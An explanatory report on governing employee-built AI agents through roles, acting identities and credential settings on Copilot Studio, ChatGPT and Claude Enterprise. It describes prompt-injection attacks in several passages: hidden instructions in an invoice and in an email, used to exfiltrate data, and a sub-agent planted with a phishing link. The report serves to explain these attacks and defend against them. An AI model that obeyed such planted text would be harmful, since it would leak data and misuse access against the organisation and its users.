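# Roles, environments and usage monitoring as controls over employee-built AI agents

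## What employee-built agents are and what a central team tries to control

An AI agent is a language model that someone has set up with instructions and tools so that it can choose and carry out steps itself. Besides answering questions like a plain chatbot, it can look up a customer's record, file a ticket or send an email, and it can do several such things in a row. Building agents used to be a job for programmers, but office staff with no programming training now do it by describing a task in ordinary language. The agents they make read company data and act in company systems.

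An agent's builder is the employee who creates it (Microsoft's documents say "maker"). The central team is the IT, security and compliance staff who administer the software for the whole organisation. A managed platform is an agent-building service that the organisation has bought and the central team can configure, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the workspace agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. Employees can also build agents elsewhere, such as on a personal account, where most of the central team's settings have no effect.

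### What happens when an agent runs

When an employee asks an agent, for example, whether a customer has paid its last invoice, the platform combines the builder's instructions, the employee's question and short descriptions of the available tools into one text. The model continues that text with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that fetches the customer's invoices. Software around the model carries out the request by connecting to the invoice system with some account's credentials, then adds the result to the text. The model continues the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces an answer.

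The model accesses the invoice system only through the platform. Before the platform carries out a tool call from the model, it can block the call, pause for a person's approval, or log it. Nearly all of a central team's controls over agents apply at that point or earlier, when someone decides which tools go on the list.

Many of those tools come from connectors, which are ready-made links that let an agent read from or act in another system, such as mail or a customer database. Others come from an MCP server, a service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic published in 2024. The server lists its tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it takes, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them. A company can write an MCP server for its own database, so agents can also use internal systems that no vendor's catalogue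 covers.

### How an agent differs from a macro or a low-code app

Employees were building their own tools long before AI agents. ITPro's *The new shadow IT*, an article on software that staff make without their IT department, gives custom spreadsheets and macros as earlier examples. A macro is a fixed list of steps that a spreadsheet program replays in order. A low-code app is more elaborate. Its builder assembles forms, tables and rules from ready-made parts and writes little or no code. Either can do damage if it is badly made, but the builder sets the steps beforehand and someone else can read them.

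When a macro emails the month's sales figures to the regional managers, someone can open it to see how it chooses the recipients. It may take the addresses from a column in the spreadsheet, which is a real weakness because whoever edits the column picks the recipients. But the macro can still only send those figures. Changing the addresses won't make it search the customer database first.

An agent makes some of those choices while it runs. In a February 2026 post on ten common mistakes in setting up agents, Microsoft's Defender security researchers explain that when an agent sends mail under "generative orchestration", the mode in which the model plans the steps, the software picks both the recipient and the content at run time. Someone who reads the agent's settings beforehand can see that it can send mail, but not to whom or with what content, because those depend on the user's question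 and on whatever the agent has read by then.

What an agent has read matters because the model receives the builder's instructions, the user's question, web pages and customers' emails as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this with text that an agent reads as content and then follows as an instruction. An attacker may type the text into the chat or plant it in a document, email or web page that the agent will open later. Planting it this way is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last twenty invoices to an outside address. A clerk would probably not notice it, but an agent that can read the mailbox and send mail might act on it.

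Janet Worthington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that such text can steer an agent into "misusing otherwise legitimate access". In the invoice case, the agent was allowed to read invoices and send mail, so a check that only covers whether the account may do each thing would pass both steps. Vendors do filter for hostile text. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio scans both what users type and the surrounding context for common injection attempts, and that its Defender product can add a second check on the agent's actions as it runs. It also tells builders that clear instructions remain vital despite these layers.

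### How an employee builds one

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a short procedure for building an agent. The employee clicks "Agents" in the sidebar and describes a job the team often does, or drops in a file. ChatGPT turns this into steps, connects the tools and helps test the agent until it works as the employee wants. Examples from OpenAI's own teams include an agent that pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report. Another researches sales leads, scores them, drafts follow-up emails and updates the customer database.

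These agents run in the cloud, so they keep working after the builder has gone home. They can start on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack, the workplace chat service. The builder can require the agent to ask before a sensitive step, such as editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. An early customer, the software company Rippling, says on the same page that one of its sales consultants built an agent from start to finish without an engineering team. The agent researches accounts, summarises sales calls and posts a briefing to the team's Slack. Because this is a testimonial published by the seller, it is fair evidence that employees build such agents, but it doesn't show how often they do.

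Other building tools let agents do less. Microsoft ranks its tools by power in an undated account of how its own IT organisation governs agents made by staff. The simplest, in the document-sharing service SharePoint, makes agents that only answer from documents in the SharePoint site where they were created. These barely meet the definition of an agent, since they choose only what to look up, but Microsoft calls them agents. The second tool, the agent builder, adds websites and internal sources from a pre-approved catalogue, but its agents still cannot take actions. In the full Copilot Studio, employees can make agents that take actions. Microsoft divides these into agents that can only read and agents that can also write, that is, change something, for example by sending mail or editing a record. An agent without write actions cannot alter records, but it can still reveal information to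 people who should not have it.

Connectors and MCP servers let an agent reach more systems, and sharing lets more people use it. In ChatGPT, colleagues can find a finished agent in a team directory or come across it in a Slack channel. Both of the simpler Microsoft tools let the builder share an agent by link. If a builder connects an agent to the customer database and then posts the link in a channel of four hundred people, all of them may gain access to the database, depending on whose permissions the agent uses. The builder may well not think of posting the link as a decision about access.

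### How common they are

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the company's Cyber Pulse security report, states that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. The figure comes from Microsoft's telemetry, the usage data its products send back, and covers agents made with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder that were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. Microsoft counts an agent as active if it is in production and, within 28 days, had at least one exchange with a user or ran by itself at least once.

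The definition is loose enough that a company of 100,000 people with one agent that answered one question in November counts toward the 80%. The count is also based on the tool used to build an agent, not on who built it. Microsoft says in a press notice on the same report that non-technical employees created many of the agents. That is probably true, but professional developers use Copilot Studio too, and the footnotes do not separate the two groups.

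Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference in November 2026 that Agent 365, its system for administering agents, held more than 50 million of them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA para empresas* (2026). Infobae does not break this number down by who built the agents or whether anyone still uses them.

ITPro reports that 22% of the US employees in a September 2026 survey by the company Pave had built an AI-generated app that they used for work. The survey covered only people who already use AI at work and whose jobs are outside IT, software engineering and cybersecurity. Because it left out people who don't use AI, the share among all employees in such jobs must be lower.

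An app built with AI is not necessarily an agent. A dashboard written by an AI coding tool may run only fixed code, as a macro does. Zapier's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools* gives some idea of what people build. For that survey, the polling firm Centiment questioned 818 US workers in May 2026, all of whom had built or deployed a working tool in the past year. About a third had no formal programming background. Of that third, 41% had made tools for analysing or charting data, 39% had made forms or other tools for collecting it, and 37% had made chatbots or assistants. This last group will include builders of both agents and plain chatbots. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed only people who had already built something, so its figures cannot show how common building is.

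None of these sources gives the number of employees who have built an agent. Ken Parmelee, another Forrester analyst, told ITPro that most people who are not developers can so far make only tools for their own productivity. If he is right, the typical employee-built agent is small, though even a small agent can read a mailbox.

### The help-desk agent and four questions

The February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers gives an example that is useful for testing controls. Someone on a company's support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool, so that it can look up customer information and give better answers. The support worker decides that the agent needs no sign-in, reasoning that only colleagues will have it and that the data belongs to employees anyway. The agent goes live without triggering an alert,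 and nobody reviews it.

This is an illustration, not an incident at a particular company. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common in real organisations but gives no count. It finds more than half of the ten mistakes on its list in this example. It is unclear from the description whose account the MCP tool uses to access the database, and whether the tool can change records or only read them.

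Sign-in, or authentication, establishes who someone is. Employees of a company that uses Microsoft's services normally sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, which holds their work accounts, and Copilot Studio steers builders towards it by default. Permission, or authorisation, determines what an account may do, such as read the support tables but not the payroll. Personal permissions depend on sign-in, because a system must know who is asking before it can look up what that person may see. Sign-in and permission both apply when a person opens an agent and again when the agent's tool opens the database. An agent set to "no authentication" skips sign-in when a person opens it, so anyone with the link can use it.

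A central team that came across this agent would want to know who owns it, what data it touches and whether it has official approval. According to Microsoft's Cyber Pulse summary, many organisations struggle to find out these things about their agents, and how many are running. Microsoft's internal IT organisation has competing aims. It wants to keep people and apps away from information not meant for them and to stop employees from making agents that break company policy. It also wants staff to be free to share what they make without causing sprawl, the accumulation of duplicate and unused agents. Aisha Hasan, a product manager there, says the company wants to encourage all its employees to build agents, which rules out the simplest control, a ban.

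Most of this comes down to four questions that a central team can put to any agent:

- Who may build it, publish it and run it? In the example one support worker did the building and the publishing alone, and settled the matter of running by turning off sign-in.
- Whose permissions does it use when it reaches another system? The database receives a request from some account, which might be the builder's, the user's or one that belongs to the agent.
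- Where does it run, and what may it connect to? Depending on what the central team had set up, the support worker might have had to start in a separate test area, or might have found the MCP tool unavailable.
- What record does it leave? The central team might be able to see that the agent exists, who opened it, which tables it queried and what it returned, or it might learn of the agent only when a colleague mentions it.

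## Roles: who may build, publish, share and run an agent

A central team controls who may build, publish and run agents mostly through role-based access control (RBAC). The team grants permissions to roles, then assigns people to those roles. In a company with 5,000 employees and four permissions, setting each person's permissions individually would take 20,000 yes-or-no settings. With five roles, the team needs 20 settings and a list of members for each role.

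The idea is much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces its model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. A later version became a US industry standard in 2004.

### The formal model

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the model using sets of users, roles, operations and objects. An operation is an action such as reading or deleting, and an object is the thing it acts on, such as a file or a database table. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. One relation pairs users with roles, and another pairs permissions with roles. A person can hold many roles, a role can have many members, and a permission can belong to several roles.

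When people log in, they start a session and activate some or all of their roles. What they may do in session s is the union of those roles' permissions, meaning everything that at least one active role allows:

available permissions(s) = ⋃ assigned permissions(r), over every role r active in s

A user's permissions are the union of those granted by their active roles, so activating another role can add permissions but never remove any. The model has no negative permissions, although products may add them. To prevent bad combinations of roles, the model uses separation of duty, which limits the roles one person may hold. An administrator specifies a set of roles and a number n, and the system refuses to give anyone n or more roles from the set. For example, a company might stop the same person from both requesting and approving spending.

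Only the core of the RBAC model is compulsory. Separation of duty is optional, so a product can fairly claim to have RBAC without it. The core requires that a system be able to list a role's members, but not its permissions. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought listing permissions was highly desirable, but did not require it because many well-accepted systems lacked the feature.

### The rights that apply to an agent

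In these terms an agent is an object, and a central team may want to grant or withhold at least seven operations on it:

- running it, either by asking it something or by putting it on a schedule
- building a new one
- editing an existing one's instructions, tools or files
- publishing it, so that other people can find it or get its new version
- publishing it with a shared connection, where the agent reaches another system through one account for everyone who runs it, possibly including people whose own accounts have no access there
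- seeing how much people use it
- administering every agent in the organisation, including the power to change or delete other people's

On these platforms, administrators use roles to decide who may build or publish agents at all, and each agent's owner decides who gets access to that agent. A builder who shares an agent for chat lets colleagues run it, and a builder who invites a co-editor lets that person change it.

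### ChatGPT workspace agents

Workspace agents were off for Enterprise customers at launch, so an administrator has to enable them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists four permissions that a role can include: browsing and running agents; creating, editing and duplicating them; publishing them to the workspace directory; and publishing them with agent-owned connections, which may be personal or shared accounts. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) adds a separate control over using agents in Slack. In it, OpenAI advises administrators to give each group of employees a custom role with the right permissions.

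OpenAI describes the publishing permission as covering the directory. Builders can also make an agent available to anyone in the organisation who has its link, and OpenAI doesn't mention links when it describes the permission. A central team that wants to stop wide distribution should test whether builders without the permission can still share agents by link.

People have one of three access levels on each agent. "Can chat" lets them use it and view its configuration, including the instructions and tools. "Can edit" also lets them change the shared draft, publish new versions and invite people to chat. The owner also controls who else can edit, whether the agent appears in the directory, and whether to delete it. Editors can change supported connectors unless the agent is live in Slack, in which case only the owner can. An editor can therefore change what an agent does for everyone who already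 uses it, but can't open it to the whole company.

Owners can give an access level to a whole group, and new members of the group get it automatically. If someone has access from several sources, the highest level applies. For example, a worker who has "Can chat" through the Support group and "Can edit" through the Agent Editors group can edit, and can still edit if removed from Support.

Workspace roles also combine permissively. A member can receive several roles, directly and through groups. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a guide for universities that use ChatGPT, states that the member's permissions are the union of all of them. It adds that an Allow in one role takes precedence over a Deny in another, so a Deny can't remove a permission that another role grants.

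### Claude Enterprise

Anthropic splits agent building in Claude Enterprise into several capabilities that a role can grant. One gives access to Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out multi-step tasks. Another lets members create skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular job, and a third lets them schedule tasks. Three more let them share skills with named colleagues, with a group or with the full organisation. A central team can let staff build for themselves without publishing by turning on the first three and leaving sharing off.

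Four levels of settings determine whether a member can use a feature: any override in the customer's contract, the organisation's own setting, the member's roles, and the member's personal setting. The strictest level applies. Roles can only narrow what the organisation's setting allows, so if an owner turns a feature off there, no role can turn it back on.

Within the role level, however, a member has every feature that any of their roles grants, and no other role can take it away. For spending, by contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* says that the strictest limit across a person's groups applies. If one group allows $200 a month and another $50, someone in both gets $50. Adding a person to a second group can therefore give them more features but a lower spending limit.

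Custom roles attach to groups, not to individual members, and they affect only members whose account type is "Custom". People with the built-in User, Admin or Owner type get that type's permissions, whatever roles their groups have. If a company copies its groups from a central staff directory, anyone an administrator has set to "Custom" by hand goes back to the type set in the directory at the next full sync, unless the directory also maps them to "Custom". Anthropic's guide warns that moving people to custom roles before configuring those roles leaves every user with no permissions, and the product has no undo.

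Anthropic also lets a role carry administrative permissions. A member who can manage "Identity & Access" can edit role definitions, including that of their own role, and can turn on full owner access, so anyone with this permission is effectively an owner. Anthropic recommends reserving it for trusted security and IT administrators.

### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio attaches its main roles to environments, which are containers with their own agents, data and rules. Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* says that an environment's security roles can allow or block creating, reading, updating and deleting agents. Employees who build agents usually hold the Environment Maker role. A System Administrator can read and update every agent in the environment.

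According to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, an agent can be shared for chat with individuals, a security group (a list of staff that administrators keep in the company's directory) or the whole organisation. It can be shared for co-authoring only with individuals, who can then view, edit, configure, share and publish the agent, but not delete it.

A co-author must hold the Environment Maker role, and Copilot Studio assigns that role automatically if a System Administrator shares the agent. A colleague whom the administrator invites to fix one agent therefore gains a role meant for building others. The sharing screen can add security roles but can't remove them, so the colleague presumably keeps the role after the sharing ends, until an administrator removes it elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) describes similar automatic assignment on its roadmap for the newer Copilot software, where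 makers can give each other Agent Viewer or Editor access.

Administrators can also limit how makers share agents. Microsoft lets administrators block makers from adding editors, block them from adding viewers, or allow viewers only as named individuals. With that last option, administrators can also cap the number of viewers per agent. The cap depends on excluding security groups, since one group could contain thousands of people. A sample script from Microsoft excludes groups and sets the cap at 20.

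These limits apply when someone tries to share an agent. If an agent already has 300 viewers when the administrator sets a cap of 20, all 300 keep their access, and the owner can only remove people until the agent complies. The limits also cover only agents that require sign-in, so they do not apply to a help-desk agent that anyone can open without signing in, like the one in Microsoft's example of common mistakes. Agents without sign-in have the widest possible audience, so the cap needs a separate rule against them.

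Copilot Studio's Analytics Viewer role gives access only to one agent's analytics page. Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026) lists the role among the April 2026 updates. The agent's owner grants it to individuals, who can't edit, share or publish the agent or open its settings. Reading conversation transcripts requires a further role. A manager can therefore use the metrics to check whether an agent is worth keeping without gaining any control over it.

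### A publishing right that nobody meant to grant

Suppose a firm of 5,000 people sets up three roles in ChatGPT. Everyone may run agents, and a group of 400 builders may also create them. Only 25 reviewers, who can't build agents, may publish them, so that someone other than the builder checks each one. When a builder finishes an agent, they transfer it to a reviewer, who reads its instructions and connections and then lists the agent in the directory.

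| Role | Members | Run | Build | Publish | Publish with a shared connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | yes | no | no | no |
| Builder | 400 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer | 25 | yes | no | yes | yes |

In March, Maya's manager adds her to the builders so that she can automate a monthly sales report. In June a reviewer goes on leave, and someone in IT adds Maya to the reviewers to cover. Both decisions are sensible, but together they give her all four permissions. She could already run agents, the builder role lets her build them, and the reviewer role lets her publish them and publish them with a shared connection. She can now build an agent, connect it to the customer database with her own account and list it for 5,000 colleagues without needing anyone else to review it.

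An auditor who checks the table will find nothing wrong, because no row combines building with publishing. Maya can do both only because she belongs to two groups. If the firm had picked reviewers at random, it could expect about two of them to be builders as well (25 × 400 ÷ 5,000). The number would probably be higher, because managers tend to choose reviewers who already know the tool.

Adding Maya to a fourth role that denies publishing would not stop her from publishing, because in ChatGPT the Reviewer role's Allow overrides the new role's Deny. A separation-of-duty rule would have worked. Under the rule ({Builder, Reviewer}, 2), the system blocks anyone from holding both roles, so IT would have got an error message in June. Where a platform offers no such rule, the firm can compare the two member lists and look for names on both. In Claude, an administrator can also choose "View effective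 role" for a member to see each permission and the role that grants it. Checking 25 reviewers that way takes an hour, but checking 5,000 employees isn't realistic.

People can also gain unwanted rights without any change in group membership. OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns that editing a custom role changes it for every group that uses it. Suppose the 400 builders are 180 people in marketing and 220 in finance, and both groups have the Builder role. If a workspace owner adds publishing rights to that role so that marketing can publish its own agents, the 220 people in finance can publish too.

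### A role that takes on each new feature

A role can gain capabilities without the customer editing it. In Claude, an administrator can give a role selected capabilities, all generally available ones, or all capabilities including those in beta. With either of the "all" settings, Anthropic adds each new capability to the role as it launches, so the administrator has in effect approved features that didn't exist when they chose the setting.

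The main switch doesn't always prevent this. A feature must be on for the whole organisation before a role can grant it, but Anthropic turns some features on by default. One example is dynamic workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These workflows let Claude run large engineering jobs that can last for hours. Members of an "All capabilities" role get them without anyone at their company deciding to allow it. Anthropic advises customers to decide which roles should have them.

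Selecting capabilities one by one avoids most of the problem, but Anthropic sometimes turns on a new capability in existing roles. It did so with "Computer access", which covers access to a member's own computer from scheduled tasks, the web or a phone. Where the organisation had the feature on, roles that already included chat, for example, received it automatically. Anthropic's reason is that this keeps users' access the same, which is fair, since people would otherwise lose something they were using. However, a central team can't treat the list of ticked boxes as a record of its own decisions.

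### A sub-agent that the owner cannot read

People who can edit the same agent may not be able to read all of it. Copilot Studio lets a builder attach a sub-agent, which is another agent that takes over questions on a particular subject. When Pluto Security, a security vendor, tested this in May 2026, a user's question on that subject made the sub-agent's instructions appear word for word as a message in the chat. By default, the main agent added nothing afterwards, and the chat window did not show that the message came from a sub-agent.

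A co-editor of an HR agent could attach a sub-agent for questions about parental leave, with instructions that contain a link to a fake sign-in page. Staff would get the link from the HR agent they trust. Pluto found that an owner with only the ordinary builder's role, Environment Maker, can't read the sub-agent's instructions. Copilot Studio stores the sub-agent as a record that belongs to whoever attached it, and Environment Makers can read only their own records of this kind. To read everyone's, the owner would need a higher role, such as System Administrator.

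Pluto sells security services and reports no company where someone has abused this. Its claim about the owner rests on which records the Environment Maker role can read. Microsoft says that co-authors can view and edit a shared agent, which most people would take to include its sub-agents. If Pluto is right, people who can edit an agent can add sub-agents to it but can't read the ones others have added. A central team should test this with two ordinary accounts before relying on either description. Pluto recommends that an administrator regularly list all sub-agents with their instructions and compare the list with the previous one. It also recommends limiting who can add sub-agents to agents in live use. ChatGPT's rule for a single agent is far more open, since anyone who can chat with the agent can view its instructions.

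### Where a role stops

The 2001 model defines a user as a human being. Ferraiolo and colleagues say the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" but leave them out for simplicity. Roles on these three platforms also belong to people, and they take effect when a person tries to do something. Removing a right doesn't necessarily undo what the person did with it. For instance, when a central team turns off the right to share projects in Claude, existing shares stay in place.

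Claude's roles can also block a connector for their members, but they don't cover connectors that a member runs on their own machine.

Maya's Builder role determines whether she can create an agent in ChatGPT. When the agent requests a customer's record, the customer database checks the account used for the request, not her ChatGPT role. A colleague in the Staff role, who can't build or publish anything, could ask Maya's agent for the same record. If the agent connects with Maya's account, the database will apply Maya's permissions to the colleague's request.

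## Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent's acting identity is the account whose permissions it uses when it reaches another system. One agent can have several acting identities, because builders choose an account for each connection. Maya's agent might read calendars with the permissions of whoever is chatting with it and read the customer database with Maya's permissions.

An acting identity takes one of three forms:

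- With end-user credentials, the agent reaches the other system as the person now using it, who needs an account there and has to sign in.
- With builder's credentials, it reaches the other system as the person who built it, whoever is using it.
- With an agent-owned account, it uses a shared connection that belongs to the agent and serves everyone who runs it.

The names in the products' menus don't quite match these forms. ChatGPT offers an "end-user account" and an "agent-owned account", but a builder can set up the agent-owned one by signing in with a personal account. The menu then still shows "agent-owned", while everyone who runs the agent gets the builder's permissions. OpenAI advises against this and recommends a service account, which is made for a piece of software and not for a person. Copilot Studio offers "end user credentials" and "maker-provided credentials". A builder who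 chooses the second option and signs in to the connection with a service account would presumably get something close to an agent-owned account. A central team therefore has to check which account a connection uses, because the label doesn't reliably show it.

### The confused deputy

The problem of lending a program someone else's permissions predates AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in its own directory with statistics on how people used the programming language, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

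The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer's own permissions would not have allowed this. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to keep the two apart. It should have used the company's permission only for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging output. He adds that the code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

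Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, some people had legitimate access to the compiler's directory, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

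An agent with its builder's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. The user supplies the request and the builder's account supplies the permission, and the database can't detect that they come from different people. The agent's case is worse in one way, because the user's permissions never reach the database when the agent connects as its builder. The compiler ran with the customer's authority as well as its own, so Tymshare could let it choose between them.

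Microsoft's security researchers list bypassing separation of duties among the dangers. Suppose a firm's purchasing system won't let anyone approve their own request. Omar, a manager, builds an agent that can file and approve purchases, connects it with his own account, and shares it with his department. An employee files a request in the purchasing system, then asks the agent to approve it. Because the request is under the employee's account and the approval is under Omar's, the system allows the purchase and logs Omar as the approver.

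### What a user can obtain through an agent

Suppose a department keeps 900 files in a folder. Leila is allowed to read 60 of them, and a colleague who has built an agent to search the folder is allowed to read all 900. The IT team has also made the agent a service account with access to 200 files, including 45 of the 60 that Leila can read.

Let P(x) be the set of files that account x may read, and let S be the set of files that the builder has set the agent's tool to search. The files that a user can obtain through the agent are then

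obtainable = P(acting identity) ∩ S

The user's own permissions count only when the user is the acting identity. If the tool searches the whole folder, S contains all 900 files, and Leila's results depend entirely on the account:

| Acting identity | Files Leila can obtain | Files among them that she may not open herself |
|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | 60 | 0 |
| Builder's credentials | 900 | 840 |
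| Agent-owned account | 200 | 155 |

These figures are upper limits. Leila might need many questions to get through 900 files, and the builder may have told the agent never to discuss salaries. But the model receives that instruction in the same text as her question, and the file store doesn't enforce it. A one-line summary of a salary review may also tell her what she wanted to know, even if she never sees the file.

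A builder can reduce the exposure by making S smaller. If the tool searches only a subfolder of 150 files, 10 of which Leila may read, the builder's credentials give her access to 140 files she couldn't otherwise open, instead of 840.

An agent that many people share has to meet a stricter condition. Nobody gains extra access through a shared account only if

P(shared account) ∩ S ⊆ P(u₁) ∩ P(u₂) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ)

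where u₁ to uₙ are all the people who can use the agent. In other words, every file the agent can reach must be one that every user may already read. If three colleagues may read 60, 200 and 700 files, the agent can safely reach at most 60, and fewer if their files don't all overlap. If they add a contractor who may read 5, the limit falls to 5. In BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, the security company gives the example of a bot in Slack that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. Guest subcontractors in Slack could use the bot to read tickets they have no access to. If a guest may read no tickets at all, then by this rule the bot can't safely reach any.

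End-user credentials meet the condition automatically, but they limit only what the user can obtain, and someone else may still obtain data through the user. BeyondTrust describes an agent that summarises a person's email. An attacker sends that person a message with hidden text telling the agent to find a password in the inbox and display an image whose web address contains it. When the user opens the summary, the request for the image sends the password to the attacker's server. The agent has read only the user's own mail, with the user's permissions. According to BeyondTrust, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak worked in much the same way.

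### When nobody is there to sign in

End-user credentials require a user who can sign in, but many useful agents run when nobody is there to do so, such as one that prepares a sales report at six on Friday morning.

In Copilot Studio, event triggers start agents that run by themselves. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* gives examples such as a new file in OneDrive, a finished task, or a set interval of time. These triggers can authenticate only with the builder's credentials. For the agent to run unattended, every tool that needs a sign-in must also use those credentials. If a tool doesn't use them, the agent sends a message asking for a sign-in and can't continue until someone responds.

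Adding a schedule can therefore change what people can get by chatting with the agent. Suppose an agent searches the sales folder with the permissions of whoever is asking. Its builder adds a Friday run, finds that it fails, and switches the search tool to their own account. Everyone who chats with the agent then searches the folder with the builder's permissions. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says that builders see a warning about their credentials before they publish an agent with triggers. The warning is well timed, but it leaves the decision to the builder.

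There may be another way, in which the builder shares the agent and each colleague signs in beforehand and sets it up to run separately on their behalf. An announcement of this feature, republished by D365Hub, gave 2 June 2025 as the date for general availability. But in May 2026, Microsoft's overview of event triggers still stated that they can use only the builder's credentials. A central team shouldn't plan around the feature until someone has seen it work.

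OpenAI requires shared connections for every app that a workspace agent uses in Slack, even though a person is present. A builder whose agent uses personal connections has to switch them before the agent will work there. OpenAI recommends a service account with only the access the job requires. For builders who use their own account, it suggests limiting what the connection can do and using a trusted channel that contains only company employees. OpenAI does not extend the shared-connection requirement to scheduled runs in ChatGPT, so a central team should test which account those runs use.

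Copilot Studio has similar gaps. Microsoft's list of places where users can sign in for an agent's tools includes Teams, SharePoint and a company's own website, but not mobile apps, the demonstration website or channels that run through Azure Bot Service.

Agents that react to incoming messages carry a further risk, because the person who starts them may be a stranger. reshmee.netlify.app's *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, describes a holiday-planning agent that receives questions by email and replies from the builder's account. The sender may have no right to read anything in the company, so anything the agent reads for them is excess access. The guide recommends leaving on only the email tool's actions for sending and replying, and turning off those that list or open emails. A hostile message could then at worst make the agent send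 mail, which is still a concern, but couldn't make it search the mailbox.

### Builders who want to lend their access

Some builders deliberately have an agent use their own credentials. Duffy (2026), in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, a question on Microsoft's forum, describes an agent connected to ServiceNow, a system for IT support requests. He wanted his team to ask it questions through Copilot or Teams and get answers with ServiceNow data. His colleagues had no ServiceNow connection and weren't going to get one, and he thought his own read-only access was enough for the purpose.

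Duffy says that a few weeks before 5 January 2026, Copilot Studio warned him that publishing would use his credentials, and he agreed. By 5 January the prompt had disappeared, and the agent asked his colleagues to sign in to ServiceNow. He called a reply from Microsoft's side wrong. On 13 January he reported that he had fixed the problem, on a coworker's advice, by changing "credentials to use" to "maker-provided credentials" under "Additional Details" in the tool's settings.

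His request is reasonable. Read-only access rules out the worst outcomes, and a whole team shouldn't need accounts to look up a ticket. But he decided who may see the company's ServiceNow data, and nobody responsible for ServiceNow had to agree. Microsoft's guidance recommends the builder's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a postcode, and the user's credentials where a company must restrict data to particular people. Support requests could fall into either category, depending on what people write in them.

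Other builders change the setting because the safer one doesn't work. A builder writing on the blog It Ain't Boring had connected an MCP server to a Copilot Studio agent, but a message kept asking him to verify his credentials. The connection looked fine and retrying didn't help, so he switched to the maker-provided option, which got the agent working.

### Which credentials Copilot Studio selects

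Microsoft's security researchers have given conflicting accounts of whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. In February 2026, they wrote that the tools default to end-user credentials and that a builder who changes this gets a warning. In the same discussion, they wrote that builders sometimes use their own credentials because these are "the default setting of certain tools", which they didn't name.

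In June 2026, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials for a tool's connection, so agents typically act with the builder's access. BeyondTrust's own article makes the narrower claim that Copilot Studio "often selects" them. BeyondTrust sells products for controlling privileged access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

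Whose permissions an agent uses seems to depend on the tool. Computer use, which lets an agent operate a Windows computer by clicking and typing, is documented as using the builder's credentials by default. Microsoft still described the tool as a preview in April 2026, and warned that anyone using such an agent can act with the builder's access on that machine. Event triggers can use only the builder's credentials.

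For ordinary connectors, the evidence favours Microsoft's account, at least from early 2026. Duffy's experience suggests the behaviour changed around December 2025, when colleagues began to get sign-in requests where he had previously got a warning. But this is one user's recollection, and Microsoft may have changed only the publishing screen. The blogger's MCP tool was also set to end-user credentials when he ran into trouble. Maxwell-Stewart may be describing computer use, or agents that customers built before the change, but he doesn't say which.

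A central team can check which credentials its builders have chosen for their agents. Microsoft's researchers provide ready-made searches for its Defender security product, including one for published agents that use author authentication and one for MCP tools that use the builder's credentials. These searches show the actual setting, which matters more than the default because a builder like Duffy can change it in a few clicks.

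### The administrator's block

Administrators can take this choice away from builders. A setting in the administration site for the Power Platform, the family of Microsoft products that includes Copilot Studio, lets them allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials or both, for one environment or a group of environments. Microsoft allows both by default, so builders keep the choice until an administrator changes the setting.

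Unlike the cap on viewers, the block affects existing agents. Every tool of every agent in the environment switches to end-user credentials, usually within about a minute. In new conversations, agents prompt users to sign in to each service, and a user without permission in that service gets nothing from it. The block covers connectors, built-in actions and automated workflows that the agent calls as tools. It also prevents agents from using stored credentials such as API keys, fixed codes that give a program access to a service.

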